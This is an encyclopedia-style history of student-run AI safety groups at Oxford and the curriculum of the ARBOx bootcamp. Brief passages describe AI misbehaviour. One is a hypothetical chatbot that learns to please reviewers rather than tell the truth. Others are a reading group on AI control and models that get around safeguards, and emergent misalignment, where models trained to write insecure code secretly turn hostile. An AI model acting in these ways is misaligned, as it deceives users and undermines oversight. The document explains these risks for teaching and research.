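# Student-run AI safety groups and research programmes at the University of Oxford

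## Which student AI safety groups has Oxford had?

Since January 2022, students and recent graduates at the University of Oxford have run a series of groups on AI safety, which aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence through technical research or policy. The groups introduce newcomers to the subject, teach short technical courses and place people in small research teams under a more experienced supervisor. The four main groups are the OxAI Safety Hub, which began in 2022; AI Safety Hub, a separate organisation that began the same year and had a research programme called Labs; the Future Impact Group (FIG), which began in 2023; and the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI), which began in 2024. Their names are easy to confuse, and people and programmes moved between them.

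Most of this history comes from the groups' own websites and announcements, and from the grant notices of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. These sources are reliable enough on names and dates, but they rarely explain how one group was related to the next, an omission that matters at two points in this history.

### AI safety and alignment

A company might train a chatbot to answer medical questions by having human reviewers score its answers, then making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The company wants true answers, but reviewers are busy and don't know everything, so they may score a confident, soothing answer above a correct one that admits doubt. After enough training, the chatbot may be very good at pleasing reviewers but only fairly good at telling the truth.

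Alignment is the part of AI safety that deals with this mismatch by trying to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Other parts of AI safety would not try to change the chatbot's goals. A company might guard the chatbot against theft or test whether it will help someone make a poison, and a legislature might require such tests before release.

The Oxford groups worry mostly about large-scale AI failures. Cambridge AI Safety Hub, a network of students and professionals in Cambridge, defines AI safety as ensuring that AI systems "don't cause catastrophic failures" as they grow more powerful and complex. The Oxford group OAISI, in its *About Us*, likewise gives catastrophic risks from advanced AI as its main focus. It counts governance (laws, institutions, company policy) as part of the field alongside technical research. The first Oxford group, two years earlier, concentrated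 on the technical side.

### Societies, nonprofits and departments

It also helps to know whether each group was a student society, a nonprofit or part of the university. A student society belongs to its members, who run it in their spare time and hand it to new officers every year or so. It costs little to start, and it can change direction or disappear when three or four people graduate. A nonprofit is separate from the university. It has its own director and accounts, and it can hire people and recruit participants from anywhere. The university employs the researchers in its departments and institutes and is responsible for their work.

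The Future of Humanity Institute was a university research group. According to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism (EA) movement, the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 to study big questions about the future of civilisation, and it shut down in April 2024. Student groups worked near such institutions without belonging to them. OAISI, for instance, held weekly project evenings in the Computer Science department but was a separate organisation.

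Oxford has three eight-week terms: Michaelmas (October to December), Hilary (January to March) and Trinity (April to June). Most undergraduates go home between terms, and the long vacation lasts from late June to early October. The groups' programmes follow this calendar, so reading groups and evening projects take a few hours a week in term, while full-time work tends to fall in the vacations. This probably explains some dates that look odd, such as a bootcamp in the last week of September.

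### The sequence of groups

| Date | Event | Kind of body |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Students found the OxAI Safety Hub inside OxAI, Oxford's general AI society | Group within a student society |
| September 2022 | Open Philanthropy funds AI Safety Hub, with Julia Karbing as director | Separate organisation |
| 2023 | Suryansh Mehta sets up FIG | Separate organisation, at first with an Oxford base |
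| Summer 2023 | AI Safety Hub runs Labs with five research teams | Programme of a separate organisation |
| September to October 2023 | Organisers advertise a two-week machine learning bootcamp in Oxford | Host unknown |
| Summer 2024 | OxAI's Safety and Governance team leaves OxAI and becomes OAISI | Independent student organisation |
| October 2024 | LASR Labs, the successor to Labs, recruits for a programme in London | London research programme |
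| December 2024 | OAISI takes applications for ARBOx, its own bootcamp | Programme of OAISI |

### Two hubs in 2022

The first group started in January inside the Oxford Artificial Intelligence Society (OxAI), a student society for people interested in any kind of AI. By that September, when the group's founders described it in *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group*, they had run talks and socials, several rounds of an introductory course, and some supervised student research projects called Labs.

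The choice of host mattered to the founders. Earlier outreach had aimed at people interested in EA or in longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The founders reported that advertising to people interested in AI reached a much larger technical audience, and that they could interest people in AI safety without appealing to EA. They also wrote that people who come because they like AI tend to think alike, and that they were trying to correct for this.

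The founders later warned, in a note at the top of the post, that they no longer endorsed everything in it and had changed their objectives and thinking significantly. They also made private the longer document that the post summarised. In a footnote to the original text, they were already reconsidering their working objective, which was to increase the number and quality of technical people going into AI safety research. They did not say what replaced it. The dates and activities in their account are probably still sound, since their second thoughts were about aims and strategy.

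AI Safety Hub appeared in the same year. Open Philanthropy described it as a new organisation that would work on movement building in AI safety, and gave it money for start-up costs and contractors. A later notice from Open Philanthropy dates that first support to September 2022.

This was probably a different project from the student group. Open Philanthropy made a separate grant for the OxAI Safety Hub, through Catherine Brewer, and called the hub "a new Oxford-based group". The grant notice has no date, but the funder converted the sum at about $1.10 to the pound, a rate that fits the autumn of 2022. If that date is right, the funder was supporting both hubs at about the same time and treating them as two projects.

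The student group and AI Safety Hub were close. The student founders gave an AI Safety Hub email address as their contact, with "oxford" before the @ sign, as if Oxford were one branch of a wider organisation. The Labs name also passed from the students' summer projects to AI Safety Hub's research programme. AI Safety Hub probably grew out of the student group or alongside it, and then took over Labs, but neither the founders' post nor the grant notices describe a formal link between the two.

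### From mid-2023 to summer 2024

In the summer of 2023 AI Safety Hub ran Labs for twelve weeks. The organisers' summary, *Five projects from AI Safety Hub Labs 2023*, describes it as a programme for early-career researchers in general and does not mention Oxford or OxAI. Labs still had a connection to Oxford through at least one participant, Louis Thomson, who worked on one of the five projects and later joined the committee of OAISI.

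The organisers were then looking for supervisors and organisers for a 2024 round. By October 2024 the programme had been renamed London AI Safety Research Labs, or LASR Labs, and was based in London. Robertson's (2024) call for applicants, *LASR Labs*, offered thirteen weeks of full-time, paid research at the office of the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared workspace that had opened in September 2023 (*Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*). Robertson cited the papers of the five 2023 teams as the programme's own record, so it clearly grew out of Labs. LASR Labs is still running, as *LASR Labs Winter 2027 applications are open* shows, but it is no longer an Oxford programme because its participants work in person in London.

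Organisers firmly planned, and may have held, a bootcamp in Oxford itself in autumn 2023. *Apply to a small iteration of MLAB in Oxford* invited about ten people to a two-week version of MLAB, a course that the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research had designed to build skills for alignment work. This notice gave a start date of 16 September, but an updated one, *Apply to a small iteration of MLAB to be run in Oxford*, confirmed the dates as 23 September to 7 October, just before Michaelmas teaching began. The notices named no host organisation and gave only a general email address, so there is no good basis for crediting the bootcamp to either hub. OAISI's later bootcamp was the same length and covered some of the same subjects.

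FIG also started in 2023, according to Mehta and Dawes in *Our Vision for FIG*. Mehta set it up to help people enter work on pressing global problems and build the skills for it. The programme had strong Oxford ties in its early days. One of its teams, Oxford Philosophy for Safe AI, took on short projects every term under philosophers from the university's Global Priorities Institute. The foundation Good Ventures calls the programme "Oxford Future Impact Group" in a grant notice. FIG has since become remote-first and narrowed its topics, which once included global health, to AI policy and philosophy for safe AI. Mehta kept some contact with the student scene and gave one of OAISI's introductory talks.

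It is much harder to establish what OxAI's own safety group did in these months. By summer 2024 OxAI had a Safety and Governance team, which OAISI names as its predecessor without saying when the team began. The team may have been the OxAI Safety Hub with a new name and a wider brief, since both worked on safety inside the same society. It may equally have been a new group, started by students who arrived after the founders of 2022 had moved on. The two groups' accounts of themselves do not show which is right, and they leave a gap from about mid-2023 to summer 2024.

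The Oxford student union lists an AI society, almost certainly OxAI, with a Safety and Governance Lead among its officers. Safety therefore had a regular place in the society's structure, alongside careers, sponsorship and entrepreneurship. The listing is undated and could come from before or after the split.

### OAISI

In summer 2024 the Safety and Governance team left OxAI and set up OAISI. OAISI names Nick Marsh and Gracie Green as its co-founders. Marsh, a computer science and philosophy undergraduate, later took leave to work with the AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario.

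The team founded OAISI for two stated reasons. It thought Oxford's AI safety community, "particularly at the undergraduate level", would benefit from a body that existed specifically to support research and education in the field, and that many people at Oxford who could do such work had not yet come across the subject or were not working on it. Neither reason quite explains why a team inside OxAI could not have done the job. The team may have wanted a group devoted to safety because OxAI also had to serve members who wanted a job in AI or a start-up, as well as those who worried about catastrophe. That broad membership had been the attraction of launching inside OxAI in 2022. It may have mattered less two years later, though OAISI does not say so.

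OAISI did both technical and governance work from the start. In its first Michaelmas term, it held introductory talks and ran a fellowship on AI safety strategy. It then made its first call for applications to the Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford (ARBOx), with a deadline in December 2024. The bootcamp offered two weeks of training to people with a fairly strong technical background.

OAISI has continued beyond its first set of officers. By spring 2025 the president was Rohan Selva-Radov, a second-year undergraduate in philosophy, politics and economics, with Marsh as an adviser and Green among the previous members. The following year James Lester, a master's student in economics, became president and Selva-Radov moved to the adviser's role. The committee in both years also included Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, a DPhil (PhD) student. OAISI later dropped the phrase about undergraduates from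 its mission statement and referred simply to the AI safety community at Oxford.

The second committee also had a Programme Manager, Juliana Eberschlag, a philosophy graduate of Queen's University in Canada. OAISI describes her work as operations, community building and programme design, which students in most societies do alongside their degrees. OAISI still calls itself a society, but with a manager alongside its student president, it operated in some ways like a nonprofit.

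## How do the groups recruit and teach newcomers?

In 2022 the OxAI Safety Hub led students through a set sequence of a talk, a reading course and then a small research project. OAISI, which began two years later, runs most of its activities in parallel, and some are for people who already do research. Its introductory course in early 2025 took two hours a week, while the hub's course normally took about four.

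### Talks, a course and projects in 2022

In *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group*, the hub's founders reported nine speaker events, each with between 24 and 73 people. An outside guide for student organisers, *AI Safety University Groups* (2022), put the audience for the first talk at about 70, so that talk probably drew close to the largest audience of the series. The organisers held socials after the talks, and the founders came to think that much of the events' value lay in these socials. This is plausible, because students probably have objections after a talk on catastrophic risk, and at a social they can discuss them with an organiser, who can then mention the course.

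The course was AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Richard Ngo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, had put together the first version of the curriculum in January 2021, and by 2022 student groups at several universities were using it. *AI Safety University Groups* describes the standard format, in which four to six participants met a facilitator for an hour and a half each week, after two and a half hours of reading and exercises on their own. Participants didn't need a background in computer science.

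The syllabus began with machine learning and the argument that AGI could threaten human survival, then moved to technical research. Participants read about reward modelling, which means training a second AI system to predict how people would score an answer, and inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring what people want from how they behave. They also covered scalable oversight, the problem of checking AI work that is too long or difficult for a person to judge unaided. Other topics were agent foundations (the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals) and careers in AI safety.

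At Oxford, 65 people signed up, in 11 groups of about six, the top of the usual range. The founders did not report how many reached the last session, but some probably dropped out, because four hours a week is a lot to add to an Oxford degree.

Projects came last, through a student programme called Labs. An organiser posting online as Wilkin1234 wrote that the projects had been great for students "later in the pipeline", and that such projects could also help less confident students see that they could contribute to safety research.

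Another reason to put the course before the projects is that many students want machine learning experience for its own sake, and a supervised project is an attractive way to get it. *AI Safety University Groups* warned that hype about AGI could lead some students to work on making AI more capable, the opposite of what the organisers wanted. Several weeks of reading about AI risk should put off some people who only want the experience, but it may also put off a good programmer who has no patience for a discussion group and would have become interested in safety by working on a safety problem.

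### Did the AI society reach more technical students?

The founders gave survey data to support their claim that publicity aimed at people who like AI had reached more technical students than EA outreach had. On average, 69% of the people at their talks had a STEM background. If the share was the same at every talk, that would be about 17 people at the smallest and about 50 at the largest. Of those who signed up for the course, 57%, or about 37 people, had a STEM background.

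These numbers show that the hub attracted technical students, but the founders gave no figures for earlier EA outreach, so it is unclear whether the hub attracted more of them. STEM also includes subjects far from machine learning, such as botany, and the figures may count people who attended several talks more than once.

The founders' best evidence is that at least two people on Redwood Research's MLAB course that summer had never come across AI safety or EA before attending the hub's events in the spring. Within a few months, the hub had found people whom EA outreach had missed and who could get a place on a demanding technical course, but it is hard to conclude much more from two people.

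Effective Altruism at Georgia Tech had a similar experience when it taught the same course to 33 people in early 2022. According to *AI Safety University Groups*, about 30 of them had had no previous contact with the group. The organisers had used university mailing lists, stressed cutting-edge research in their publicity and offered a free book to anyone who filled in a one-minute form. About 15 of the 33 planned to work in AI safety afterwards. The Oxford founders did not report a comparable figure for their own course.

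So an EA group could also reach technical newcomers, as long as it advertised a course about AI. According to the guide, using an AI safety club's name could help with marketing but didn't matter much overall. This supports the Oxford founders' advice to aim publicity at people who like AI more than it supports the idea that a group has to start inside an AI society, although a society like OxAI presumably gives a new group some initial members and a mailing list.

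Of those who signed up for the course, 43% came from outside STEM, so the group was more varied by subject than the founders' worry about like-minded recruits suggests. But a philosopher who already finds AI fascinating may share many assumptions with the programmers in the group, and a count of degree subjects would not show that.

The founders later disowned parts of the post without saying which, so it is unclear how much of this advice they would still give. If they also gave up their original objective, they would no longer consider a large technical audience much of a success.

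### OAISI's introductory fellowships

OAISI's first course was the Strategy Fellowship, in Michaelmas term 2024. A "fellowship" here is a selective discussion course, not an academic post. OAISI described the course's subject as the "metastrategy" of AI safety, roughly how people in the field should decide what to work on. A participant might ask whether another hundred researchers would do more good in technical research or in government.

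In Hilary term 2025, OAISI provisionally replaced it with the AI Safety Fellowship, which had similar aims but a clearer structure. Groups of five to eight people met for two hours a week with a facilitator, starting in the second week of term. For three weeks everyone studied the strategic questions that advanced AI raises. Those who continued then joined either a technical or a governance group, depending on their background and interests, and spent three weeks on ways to reduce the risks.

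Participants had to be accepted again for the second half, so some could finish after three weeks, or six hours in total. This lets people who are merely curious commit to very little, and lets the organisers save the specialist groups for people who have shown interest.

The biggest change from the 2022 format was that participants did all the reading during the session. Facilitators brought printed copies and snacks. Students with heavy workloads could still take part fully, and nobody had to discuss a paper they hadn't read. However, participants covered the material in less depth. A group that spent half of each session reading would have had about six hours of reading and six of discussion in the whole programme. A participant in the 2022 course who did all the preparation would have passed six hours of reading and exercises in the third week.

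OAISI paid its facilitators by the hour. Besides leading the discussion, they had to answer questions between sessions and find times when everyone could meet. Volunteers easily neglect these tedious jobs, so the pay was probably worth it.

OAISI invited applications from people who were already worried about extreme risks from AI and wanted to learn about the field more systematically. It also invited people with a technical or policy background who wanted to "understand and evaluate the case" for working on those risks. Including people with a policy background and offering a governance track made the programme broader than the hub's technical course. This may have eased the self-selection problem that worried the hub's founders, though applicants still had to be interested enough in the subject to apply.

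OAISI was also open about its beliefs. In 2022 *AI Safety University Groups* had suggested leaving the terms "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk" out of publicity to seem more mainstream, but OAISI told visitors to its home page that catastrophic risk from advanced AI "may be the defining issue of our time". This probably put some students off, though it let those who stayed know what sort of group they were joining.

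It is unclear whether the shorter course worked better than the old one, because OAISI's announcements describe the design of the fellowships but not how many people applied, finished or went further.

### What a beginner gets, and what a DPhil student gets

A student who heard about OAISI in October 2024 could attend introductory talks by Orshi Dobe, Suryansh Mehta and Michael Aird, book a one-to-one conversation with a committee member and apply for the Strategy Fellowship. The AI Safety Fellowship, which had a governance track, followed in the new year. Newcomers did not need technical training. In its *Resources and FAQ*, OAISI said that some general familiarity with how developers train AI systems was very helpful, but that people could pick this up without formally studying AI. It referred those with doubts about AI safety to lists of common objections and replies, and offered to talk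 through any other uncertainties.

OAISI referred people who wanted more depth to other organisations. It recommended, especially for the vacations, the courses of BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety online. It suggested that people who already knew the basics apply to FIG or two other programmes, MARS and SPAR, to start a research portfolio. Someone who became interested just as the long vacation began could write to OAISI, which might put them in touch with a researcher or a formal programme so that they didn't lose three months. Because these options existed, OAISI had less need to make its own introductory course thorough.

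A DPhil student in machine learning doesn't need any of this, but may well be the only person in their research group who works on safety. In 2025, OAISI ran technical roundtables on Monday evenings for people in this position, where researchers discussed new developments over dinner. People had to apply to attend. There was also a reading group on AI control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it may be trying to get around its developers' safeguards. OAISI listed the group as full at one point, and encouraged others to set up their own small reading groups.

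The student might also have been paid to facilitate a fellowship group. Researchers visiting Oxford could get in touch too, which gave the regulars new people to talk to.

Beginners and researchers were most likely to meet at the project evenings, held on Thursdays in term in the Computer Science department. These ran from six to nine (an earlier version started at five), and OAISI provided pizza and suggestions for projects. Arjun Khandelwal, a first-year undergraduate who helped to run them, called them a coworking group in OAISI's *Current members*. People worked on something related to AI safety in the same room and could ask each other for help. Unlike Labs, the evenings came with no promise of a supervisor. Three hours a week over a term is 24 hours, which is enough to reproduce a small published result or find out that an idea doesn't work, but rarely enough for a paper.

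Full-time research requires much more technical skill than the evening projects, and OAISI tries to narrow this gap with its two-week bootcamp, ARBOx.

OAISI runs this range of activities because it set out to support the people already working on AI safety in Oxford and to bring in new ones, mainly students. A small committee has to do both, so an organiser who spends an evening hosting dinner for a dozen researchers has less time for first-years. It isn't obvious which does more good. The researchers are more likely to produce something soon, but most of them would have stayed in the field anyway.

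### Who runs OAISI

OAISI's *Get Involved!* page gave newcomers the programme manager, Juliana Eberschlag, as their default contact, and directed them to the weekly mailing list for news of events, reading groups and research programmes. The page also invited applications to a General Committee from people who wanted to help in a more hands-on way. In 2025-26 the executive committee consisted of James Lester as president, the programme manager, two other members and an adviser.

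Student groups are fragile because their organisers graduate. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, the founders of a group at the University of British Columbia write that they found it hard to choose successors in time, even though they knew they would soon be leaving. They advise others to start early by talking one-to-one with their keenest members. AI safety groups may find this especially hard because they recruit people who want to do research, who may not want to book rooms and chase replies, or be good at it.

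OAISI's first changes of leadership went fairly smoothly. Both co-founders had stepped back by spring 2025, but four of the six people OAISI listed as current members or advisers that spring were still on the executive committee the following year. Lester had spent a year on the committee and helped to run the introductory programmes before becoming president. His predecessor, Selva-Radov, had stayed on as the adviser and could tell him how things had worked the year before. Later presidents might come from the General Committee in the same way.

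Graduate students also help, because some can stay longer than undergraduates. An undergraduate who joins in the second year of a three-year degree has at most two years, and the last ends in final exams. Farrugia-Roberts could stay longer as a DPhil student, and Thomson stayed on the committee after finishing his master's degree.

The programme manager may matter more than any of these arrangements. A manager can keep the mailing list going in the exam season, remember which room was too small last year and answer emails in August. Graduates working full-time were already assisting the OxAI Safety Hub in 2022, according to *AI Safety University Groups*. Having staff doesn't guarantee that a group will last, though. The hub's name later fell out of use, and much depends on whether someone keeps paying the staff.

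### The programme in 2026

Eberschlag hosted all seven events on OAISI's public calendar for 2026, three of them with Lexi Scholefield. Two were drop-in sessions at Trajan House, an Oxford office building, for people applying to summer programmes in AI safety. The other five were purely social, with two pub socials at the Plough Inn and three pizza picnics in Christ Church Meadow. This fits the 2022 founders' view that much of the value of talks came from the socials afterwards, but socials are also much easier to organise than a speaker series. The calendar probably leaves out some of the year's teaching, because OAISI also announces reading groups and research programmes through its mailing list.

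OAISI supplied volunteers for a larger event, a free one-day conference at the university's Examination Schools on 14 May 2026, according to the organisers' *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026*. Helping at the conference was an easy way for a student who had just finished an introductory course to meet researchers from outside Oxford. OAISI's *Apply for ARBOx4* (2026) gives the dates of the fourth round of ARBOx as 28 June to 10 July.

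The presidency has probably changed hands since then. In 2025-26, Lester was in the final year of a two-year master's course and Selva-Radov was in the final year of a three-year degree, so both would normally have finished by the summer of 2026. Eberschlag and Farrugia-Roberts would then be the most likely to carry the group's experience into the new academic year.

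## What do participants learn in the two-week Oxford bootcamp?

Over ten working days, ARBOx participants write a small language model from scratch, trace how it arrives at particular answers, learn the basics of reinforcement learning and finish with a short research project. OAISI ran the course four times between January 2025 and July 2026, using material that originated in Redwood Research's MLAB.

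### From MLAB to ARBOx

Redwood Research ran its first Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in January 2022 with 28 participants. Redwood's *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for Alignment Bootcamp* offered about 40 places in the next round.

The small Oxford version planned for autumn 2023 cut the course from three weeks to two, with two or three teaching assistants. The organisers offered free housing to people from outside Oxford and paid for travel within the UK. In the curriculum that Rio P posted, participants would build nearly everything themselves. To practise PyTorch, the standard software library for machine learning, they would first write a raytracer, a program that draws a scene by following rays of light. They would then build an image-recognition network and their own version of backpropagation, the procedure that works out how much each number in a network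 contributed to its error. They would start on language models on the fifth day. The second week would have three days on the inner workings of language models and two on reinforcement learning, with no time for projects.

ARBOx's syllabus is based indirectly on MLAB, through two other programmes. It condenses the syllabus of ARENA, which based its own curriculum partly on MLAB. OAISI's *Apply for ARBOx* (2024) also credits CaMLAB, a bootcamp run by the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, as the inspiration for ARBOx's syllabus. CaMLAB was a two-week course based on MLAB, according to a notice on the EA Forum, and it accepted people with no experience of machine learning.

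### The four rounds

| Round | Dates | Intended participants | What OAISI offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARBOx1 | 6 to 17 January 2025 | People with a fairly strong technical background who were new to transformers or interpretability | Accommodation, meals, part of travel costs |
| ARBOx2 | 30 June to 11 July 2025 | Mainly postgraduates and working professionals, with some strong undergraduates | Accommodation for people from outside Oxford, lunch, possible help with travel |
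| ARBOx3 | Probably January 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
| ARBOx4 | 28 June to 10 July 2026 | People eager to do technical AI safety work | As for ARBOx2 |

The date of the third round is a guess based on Lester's remark that the course fits into the two weeks between New Year and the start of the Oxford term. Lester was OAISI's president at the time and worked on admissions for the second and third rounds.

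Applicants needed basic linear algebra, some Python and some knowledge of AI safety, for example from an introductory course. They didn't have to be Oxford students. For the first round, OAISI particularly encouraged strong applicants who planned to work in governance, because it thought a basic understanding of machine learning was useful in many safety jobs.

Those requirements are modest, but OAISI (2026) warned that many more applicants met them than it could take. It gave no numbers, though ARBOx2 must have had at least 19 participants, because 19 answered a survey question. For comparison, ARENA (2026) had 571 applications for its summer round in London, which 26 people completed. ARBOx4 was free for everyone admitted, so participants mainly had to commit two weeks of their time.

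OAISI also planned a second stream in 2026 for generalists, meaning people who might run organisations, assess grant applications or explain AI risk to the public. They would have practised forecasting, writing and planning new projects, partly through tabletop exercises, and wouldn't have needed a technical background. OAISI thought careers outside research were probably underrated. It had warned that the stream depended on how many people applied and how suitable they were. It later dropped the stream without giving a reason, but didn't rule out trying again.

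### Ten days in summer 2025

The fullest timetable comes from Lovkush, a former ARBOx teaching assistant, who recalled the second round in a comment on *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* (2026).

| Day | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | Convolutional networks, which process images |
| 2 | Transformers, the design behind modern language models |
| 3 | The induction circuit |
| 4 | The indirect-object circuit |
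| 5 | More interpretability, probably sparse autoencoders |
| 6 and 7 | Reinforcement learning |
| 8 to 10 | Project |

Each day began with a lecture, and participants spent most of the remaining time programming in pairs. Researchers gave short talks over lunch. When a commenter on OAISI's *Apply to ARBOx2* (2025) asked whether this was really an interpretability course, an organiser replied that half the time went on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal calculations produce its output. That roughly matches the timetable if the transformer day is counted as interpretability.

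The course is on language models, but it begins with image networks, which are a fairly gentle way to practise building and training a network. A convolutional network slides a small grid of numbers over an image, so it can detect an edge wherever the edge appears. In many image networks, each layer adds its result to what it received instead of replacing it, and participants see this again the next day in transformers.

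### Building GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by current standards, with about 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and it runs on a laptop. Its general design is still close enough to that of larger models to be worth learning.

Participants write the model as a series of steps. The first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 50,257. The program looks up a list of 768 numbers (a vector) for each token and adds another vector for its position in the text. The vectors then pass through twelve blocks. In each block, an attention layer moves information between tokens, and a small neural network processes each token separately. The last step turns the final token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next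 token. To write a sentence, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Attention is the hard part. Each attention layer in GPT-2 small has twelve heads, and each head computes

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each with d = 64 numbers. These form the rows of Q, K and V respectively. Multiplying Q by the transpose of K compares every query with every key, and a high score means one token should take a lot of information from another. The program sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity so the model can't use the text it is supposed to predict.

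Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for the row, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The head then averages the values using these weights. Dividing by √d, which is 8 here, keeps the scores from growing with the vectors' dimension, d. Very large scores would put almost all the weight on one token and make the model harder to train.

Participants can check their work by loading OpenAI's trained parameters into their own program. It produces fluent English if they have written everything correctly, but mixing up two dimensions usually turns the output into rubbish.

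ARENA also has a day on building GPT-2, and one participant in its summer 2026 round felt they had "learned months of work in just a few hours". ARENA's participants rated their confidence in building a simple one-layer transformer at 6.6 out of 10 before the course and 9.2 after it.

### How an induction head completes a pattern

On the third day, participants examine the internals of a trained model to explain one of its behaviours. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, language models tend to predict "B" next. They can do this even with names that never appeared in training, so they can't simply be recalling common phrases.

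Take the text "Vera Lund met Vera", and treat each word as one token. Two heads work together to predict "Lund".

The first head, in an early layer, moves information from each token to the next, so the vector for "Lund" now includes the information that the previous token was "Vera". The second, called an induction head, is in a later layer. At the final "Vera", its query matches keys that carry the information that the previous token was "Vera". The invented scores below show the calculation.

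| Token | Token before it | Query times key | Divided by 8 | Weight after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | none | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |
| Lund | Vera | 40 | 5 | 98.0% |
| met | Lund | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |
| Vera | met | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |

Nearly all the weight is on "Lund". The head copies information about that token into the final position, which raises the score of "Lund" as the next word. This mechanism needs at least two layers, because the second head uses the first head's output.

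A good way to find induction heads is to give the model a random string of tokens twice in a row. Knowledge of ordinary English doesn't help the model predict the second copy, so a model that predicts it well must be using the first. Participants can then look for heads that put most of their attention on the token just after the current token's earlier occurrence.

The fourth day's circuit is more complicated. Given "When Asha and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave the keys to", GPT-2 small predicts "Asha". Redwood Research worked out which attention heads are responsible. Roughly, some heads detect that "Tom" has appeared twice, others use this to make later heads attend less to "Tom", and the last group copies the remaining name. OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford* (2025) gives this study as an example of a paper participants would replicate.

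Researchers can test such an explanation by running the model on a second sentence, in which Asha gives the keys away, and recording the output of one head. They then rerun the model on the original sentence with that recorded output in place of the head's normal one. If the prediction moves from "Asha" towards "Tom", the head matters for the task. This is much better evidence than a picture of attention weights, which shows where a head gets its information but not whether the answer depends on it.

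Completing a pair of names is very different from dangerous behaviour, but safety researchers study small circuits partly because they hope to explain larger ones in the same way, and eventually to tell whether a model is deceiving its users. Participants can learn the method in two days of exercises, though the exercises can't show whether it will work for detecting deception.

### Two days of reinforcement learning

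Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding some of its actions, which makes those actions more likely. ARENA's material on this covers deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates how much future reward each action will bring, and PPO, a method that improves a system's behaviour in small steps. It then applies PPO to language models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). ARBOx promises only a brief introduction to these subjects.

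In RLHF, a reward model stands in for the human reviewers, and training increases the average value of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to question x, π is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original model would have given it. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the original model, and β sets its size. Without the penalty, training can produce strange answers that happen to score highly. The penalty does little to correct the medical chatbot whose reviewers like soothing answers, because the reviewers' mistake is already in r.

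ARENA spends a week on reinforcement learning, and some of its participants still found the lectures too condensed. ARBOx participants probably learn what the methods do but gain little skill in making them work.

### Steering, misalignment and a 2026 project

The planned syllabus for 2026 still began with GPT-2 small, but it named two newer subjects. One was steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour while it runs. In the method Willison describes in *Representation Engineering*, the researcher gives the model pairs of prompts such as "Act extremely happy" and "Act extremely sad", records its internal vectors for each, and finds the direction that separates the two groups. The simplest way is to subtract the average "sad" vector from the average "happy" one. Adding a multiple of this direction to the model's vectors as it writes should make its answers happier, and subtracting it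 should make them sadder.

The other was emergent misalignment. Researchers have found that a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without telling the user, may also start to give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. OAISI gave this as an example of the frontier research that participants would replicate. Emergent misalignment is closer to the failures that worry OAISI than the indirect-object circuit is, and a small team can reproduce it on an open model.

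One project from the 2026 round, *Intentional Control of Internal States in Gemma 3 27B* (Kamp, 2026), shows what a participant can do by the end of the bootcamp. It used an open model from Google to repeat part of an Anthropic study. The original study, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), tested, among other things, whether Claude models could control their internal states. In this test, the researcher tells a model to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, or while not thinking about it, and then measures how strongly the word shows up in the model's internal vectors.

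Kamp used 50 words and 50 sentences, and added a control prompt that never mentioned the word, for a total of 5,050 runs. In 712 of the 2,500 "think" runs, the model failed to write the exact sentence, usually because it added the word to it. Kamp excluded those runs.

Kamp's first measure compared the model's vectors with a vector for the word. The "think" instruction had an effect in the second half of the network, but it was small compared with the normal variation between words. The second measure used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a vector down into a few parts that are easier to interpret. Parts related to the word were active under "think" and almost never under "don't think", though Kamp had checked only a few of them by hand. For the third measure, a decoder described the vectors in English, and another AI model scored how clearly each description referred to the word.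 The average score out of 100 was 54.4 for "think", 1.2 for "don't think" and 0.04 for the control.

MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) summarises the result by saying that Gemma "amplified requested concepts much more reliably than it suppressed them". That is a little misleading, because a score of 1.2 leaves hardly anything to suppress. It's also unclear whether the model suppressed anything, because Kamp didn't include a prompt that mentioned the word without any instruction about it, and such a prompt might have scored just as low.

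ARBOx paid for the project's computing, which cost less than $60. Kamp wrote that the main lesson was how many free choices this research involves and how much they matter. Two problems would not have been visible in the final graph. The original study's method of making word vectors looked reasonable on Gemma but failed a basic check, and Kamp's first method of choosing autoencoder parts guaranteed a baseline of zero.

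### Does the course teach people or select them?

In 2026, Lovkush, by then a research manager at MATS, proposed that ARENA should replace most of its exercises with research. After an optional week on tools and working habits, participants would do four one-week projects. They would have to know the existing ARENA material before they arrived and might take an automated test on it.

Lovkush argued that ARENA's exercises are small and come with ready-made tests and a right answer, while researchers have to decide what to try and whether to believe the result. On this view, ARENA mainly benefited the field by signalling participants' ability to other programmes. Part of the evidence was that at least four people who had taken ARBOx, a much shorter course in Oxford, had gone on to selective fellowships, one at Anthropic, one at MATS and two at LASR Labs.

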